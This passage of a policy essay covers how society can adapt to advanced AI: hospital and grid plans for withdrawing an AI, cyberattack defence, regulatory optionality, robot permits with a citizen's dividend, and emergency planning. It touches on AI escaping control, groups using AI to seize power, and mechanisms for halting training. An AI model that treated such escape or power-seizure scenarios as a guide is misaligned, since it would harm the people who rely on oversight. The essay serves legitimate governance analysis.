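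The plan also has to specify who can order a withdrawal. The senior doctor on duty is a sensible choice, because the hospital's managers would lose income from a withdrawal and the AI's maker would lose a customer. The doctor should base the decision on instruments and records that the AI can't alter. A separate team should decide when to return each task to the AI, starting with those in which a mistake does the least harm.

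A hospital can't plan for all of this alone. Without AI, it might be able to treat only 70% of its usual patients and would send the rest to nearby hospitals. If every hospital in the city used the same AI and disconnected it on the same day, there would be nowhere to send them. A regional health authority could require neighbouring hospitals to use different AI systems, or pay for spare beds and staff.

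A power grid would need faster arrangements, since supply and demand have to match from second to second. Operators could run simpler automatic controls alongside the AI, ready to take over without waiting for a person, and switch to them regularly to test them.

Plans like these protect an organisation from the AI it uses. They would not stop someone elsewhere from using AI to make a virus, and the hospital would still have to treat the people who caught it.

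## Preparing society for AI that arrives anyway

Hospitals can't prevent attacks that start elsewhere, but society can make those attacks harder to carry out and less damaging. Reducing the harm from a change, rather than preventing the change, is called adaptation. It is useful whether or not governments delay more powerful AI, because existing models would stay in use during a pause and keep getting cheaper to run.

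### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps by which AI causes harm. Developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Pauses and limits on release act on the first two steps. Adaptation assumes that those two have happened and acts on the other three, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its wider effects.

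Bernardi and his co-authors recommend adaptation partly because limits on AI capabilities become less effective as AI gets cheaper to build. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020.

Adaptation doesn't have that problem, but it can be slow. People widely understood the dangers of smoking for decades before society did much to reduce it.

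### A cyberattack on a water company

Suppose criminals use AI to find a flaw in a water company's software and shut down its pumps. Governments can help deter such attacks by agreeing to prosecute attackers across borders. The company can defend itself by using AI to find and fix the flaw first, and by sharing warnings with other utilities. If the attack succeeds, spare pumps, manual controls and a rehearsed restart limit the damage, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost.

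Modest improvements at each step add up quickly. With invented numbers, suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs $50 million. Halving all three figures cuts the yearly loss by seven-eighths:

100 × 10% × $50 million = $500 million

50 × 5% × $25 million = $62.5 million

But if AI then let criminals attempt eight times as many attacks, the loss would be back at $500 million.

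Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025" (Clubic, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited has roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

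Large companies can keep up with some of this. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, as "Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws" (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reports. Others are struggling. "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes" (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The list marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a confirmed fix, although maintainers may still be working on recent reports.

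Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models are six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity, so defenders using the best models have about that long to find flaws before anyone can look for them with a comparable downloadable model. This head start is useful only if someone fixes the flaws. A volunteer team that received 1,000 reports and fixed 100 a month would still have 350 left after six and a half months. Paying for more maintainers might therefore do more good than finding more flaws.

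In October 2026, defenders had to act within days on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers had found the flaws using OpenAI and Google models, and word leaked before the emergency fixes were ready. "PHP2Shell postmortem" (TechTarget, December 2026) says the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to "PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive" (SC Media UK, October 2026).

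### Radical optionality

Preparing for dangers that nobody has identified yet is harder. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They start from four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI could plausibly arrive within ten years.
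2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
3. A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Building institutions that can provide this oversight takes years.

They recommend these policies:

- Companies report sensitive safety information to a government agency and publish the rest. Independent auditors later check both the safety plans and whether companies follow them.
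- The law protects employees who report a serious danger, even if their company has broken no law.
- Agencies, allied governments and AI companies set up secure ways to share information about risks.
- Regulators can update definitions, and some rules take effect only when a stated trigger occurs.
- Governments test frontier models themselves and help to pay for independent testers.
- Governments set security standards that protect model weights and secret algorithms from theft.
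- Agencies pay enough to hire experts, and keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies.
- The US Congress doesn't override state AI laws until it has decided what should replace them.

A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 shows why definitions need updating. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have required another bill. Months later, DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version.

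Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because they would spend almost any amount of public money on it. They think the stakes justify paying for even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless. That reasoning would justify nearly any measure, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. But many of their proposals are cheap. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

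### Between the market and a ban

Winter and Bullock accept much of the case for leaving technology to the market. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But nobody wants private citizens to be free to buy nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might have military uses of similar importance. Governments will therefore step in eventually, and an unprepared government is likely to write clumsy rules in a hurry.

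They also reject strict precaution, because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made almost irrelevant. Rules are also hard to change, and AI might prevent a war or a pandemic. They add that research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it. But followers who copy the leaders would also slow down, which weakens this last point.

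The strategy preserves fewer options than its name suggests. Governments can still decide how to regulate AI, but while they wait, companies build, publish and sell systems that society can then no longer choose to do without.

### Powers that come too late or go too far

Nothing on Winter and Bullock's list would let a government halt a dangerous training run. To do that, even well-informed officials would need a new law or an existing emergency power, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first suspecting that it had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, and Congress could hardly have written and passed a law in that time.

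Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which the government appeared to punish the company for a legal position in contract negotiations, using powers meant for foreign adversaries. Yet in an emergency, officials might need to do some of the same things, such as forcing a company to change a model. One safeguard Winter and Bullock suggest is to let governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

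Their own idea of rules with triggers could solve part of the problem. A legislature could require in advance that a company stop training if a model reaches a certain level of ability, and that courts review the order within days. This would be faster than passing a law during a crisis and harder to abuse than a general emergency power, but someone would have to define the trigger well.

Governments have adopted parts of the strategy. California and New York require leading developers to publish safety policies, and the EU also requires reports. Since August, the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose models and restrict their sale, according to "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026). Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as the American equivalent receives.

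### Permits and a citizen's dividend

Under Plan A, governments would sell permits for robots and AI chips and use the money to pay people who lose their wages to AI. They would limit the number of robots and chips, and companies would need a permit for each one they used. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* explains that this system would capture a large share of the extra wealth from AI. It would also slow growth.

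The American government would pay most of the fees to adults as a citizen's dividend. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts the scenario's dividend at $45,000 a person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Scott Alexander's summary in *Introducing Plan A* gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

The first payment is at least consistent with the scenario's permit prices. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots, and a permit costs about $200,000. Permits for all of them would be worth

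80 million × $200,000 = $16 trillion

and paying $45,000 to about 270 million adults would take roughly $12 trillion. But that is around 40% of everything the American economy produces today, so the dividend depends on the scenario's extraordinary growth.

Later payments are harder to explain, because the dividend rises 22-fold between 2032 and 2035, while the rules let the economy grow at most eightfold in three years. Part of the difference may come from falling prices, since the dividend rises with the supply of compute and Alexander's figures adjust for extreme deflation. The dividend would have to take a growing share of the economy to account for the rest.

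The scenario also has the United States pay adults in other countries, except China, which has its own boom. These payments average $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035. If the American and foreign payments began together, an American would at first receive about 38 times as much as someone abroad, and 100 times as much by 2035. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* calls for designing a global dividend system before AI wealth becomes so concentrated.

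The policy researcher Séb Krier thinks Plan A gets much of the economics wrong. According to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, Krier doubts that AI will spread as quickly as the plan assumes, that its profits will go mostly to the laboratories, or that redistributing them through a basic income is the best response. Economists at Anthropic's research institute also expect much less growth by 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths. The most extreme has 15% growth, far below the 85% in Plan A, and nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed. The mildest adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

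### Other ways to share the income

The forecasts differ widely, so a good policy should work under several of them. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies by this standard and by whether each would protect people's welfare, preserve their control over their lives, and be feasible.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, proposed a dividend that depends on AI sharply raising productivity and concentrating wealth. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that the money would also fund job training and independent oversight of AI. Bores compares the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. Because the payments would depend on the gains from AI, the government wouldn't have to promise a sum it could afford only if AI transformed the economy.

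Other proposals would give the public a share of AI companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions public wealth funds, shared equity and basic income as options if disruption is extreme. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an AI wealth fund. Saunders writes in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* that President Trump has said he is exploring federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

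The case for ownership is that it may last longer than a benefit. Epoch AI points out that rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly, and could continue to do so. But this support lasts only while taxpayers keep paying for it, so people might reasonably want a stronger guarantee. Public ownership isn't permanent either. The US government took over telephone and telegraph lines in June 1918 but gave up control in July 1919, and the telephone business became a private monopoly again (Fortune, 2026).

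A government that owned part of an AI company would earn more when the company grew faster, which could make it less willing to order a pause.

### Emergency plans, incident reports and people who can take over

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours, but human institutions would not speed up nearly as much.

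MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to prepare for more than AI escaping control. New weapons might spread, a small group might use AI to seize power, and countries might claim resources in space before anyone had agreed on rules. They argue against leaving such problems to a trustworthy superintelligence, as some people hope to do, because several would arise before it existed and early decisions could be hard to change. How fast events would move is uncertain, but a plan for a crisis that lasts 31 hours would also help in one that lasts two weeks.

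Planners can find weaknesses in a policy by writing out, step by step, how it is supposed to succeed. The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A partly for this reason, and compares its method with the exercises that armed forces and pandemic agencies use. Even a detailed story can miss an obvious possibility. A reader of the project's announcement complained that the scenario ignores the chance that the American government takes over the AI companies. Frightened politicians may prefer a takeover because it is the simplest option, so an emergency plan should cover it.

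Such a plan should name who can order a company to stop, who replaces them if they are unreachable, and how officials will communicate if an attack disables the internet. Officials also need to rehearse the plan. A drill might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before the company needed it in September.

Incident reports help people notice problems that no single organisation can see. AI often contributes to harm indirectly, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, so one hospital might mistake a strange failure for bad luck when ten hospitals comparing reports would recognise a pattern. The researchers want governments to collect such reports and repeatedly identify risks, choose responses and measure whether the responses work.

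They also discuss institutions that gradually leave important decisions to AI. Regulators could forbid this in high-stakes roles until a system has proved trustworthy, much as new medicines have to pass trials. A government agency could also remove an AI that made harmful decisions. Removal works only if a person can take over, which is another reason for employers to keep staff in practice without AI.

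### Whether preparation weakens prevention

Preparation could make people less determined to prevent the danger. Environmentalists had this worry about climate adaptation. Al Gore, in *Earth in the Balance* (1992), called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness", though he later changed his mind. In experiments published in 2015, Amanda Carrico and colleagues found little sign that learning about adaptation reduced people's support for cutting emissions. Adaptation also receives a minority of climate finance, 27% according to an estimate cited by Bernardi and his co-authors. But neither finding shows what governments would have spent on prevention if adaptation had not been an option.

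Some measures that prepare society for AI would also make a pause easier to enforce, including safety reports, whistleblower protection and secure model weights. Winter and Bullock oppose an international ban on frontier development, but argue that people who want one should still support their proposals in the meantime.

A citizen's dividend is more likely to weaken prevention. Voters who live on it would have reason to oppose even a halt to new chips, because under Plan A the payments rise with the supply of compute. Governments could reduce this conflict by saving part of the permit fees in a fund that would keep paying the dividend during a pause.

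Better defences could also encourage more companies to publish their models' weights, which Bernardi and his co-authors count as a benefit of adaptation. If the defences later proved too weak, publishing the weights would be a mistake the companies could not undo.

How much it matters if preparation takes money or political attention away from a pause also depends on the expected danger. Preparation can prevent much of the harm from cyberattacks and remedy some of the rest. It might achieve almost nothing against a hostile superintelligence, and no remedy is possible after extinction. People who think extinction is likely therefore have good reason to object if preparation comes at the expense of a pause.

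### What to start first

The measures that take longest need to begin earliest. A government can send payments within weeks if it has a law and a list of recipients, as the United States did during the pandemic in 2020, but it can't train a team of inspectors that quickly. The lead times below are rough judgments.

| Measure | Who proposed it | What it protects against | Lead time | Can it be undone? | Adopted by December 2026? |
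|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI to find and fix software flaws | Bernardi and colleagues | Cyberattacks | Days to months for each flaw | Rarely needs to be | Yes, by many companies |
| Safety reports and publication | Winter and Bullock | Governments learning of dangers too late | One to two years | Yes, by repeal | California, New York and the EU |
| Whistleblower protection | Winter and Bullock | Companies hiding dangers | About a year | Yes, by repeal | Partly, in California and the EU |
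| Government testers and expert staff | Winter and Bullock | Badly informed rules | Several years | Yes, but rebuilding is slow | Partly, most fully in Britain |
| Security for model weights | Winter and Bullock | Theft by states or criminals | Several years | Yes, though a theft can't be | Partly, by companies |
| Permits for robots and chips | AI Futures Project | Runaway growth and concentrated wealth | Several years, and a deal with China | Harder once budgets rely on the fees | No |
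| Citizen's dividend | AI Futures Project; Bores has a smaller version | Lost wages | Weeks once a law exists | Hard, because people come to rely on it | No |
| Shared incident reports | Bernardi and colleagues | Repeated failures | One to two years | Yes | Partly, in the EU |
| Manual fallbacks and drills | Bernardi and colleagues | AI that fails or that someone hacks | Months, or years if staff need training | Yes, but skills fade | Common for power cuts, rarer for AI |
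| Early rules for new weapons, space and concentrated power | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Crises during very fast progress | Years of negotiation | Depends on the treaty | Only older treaties |
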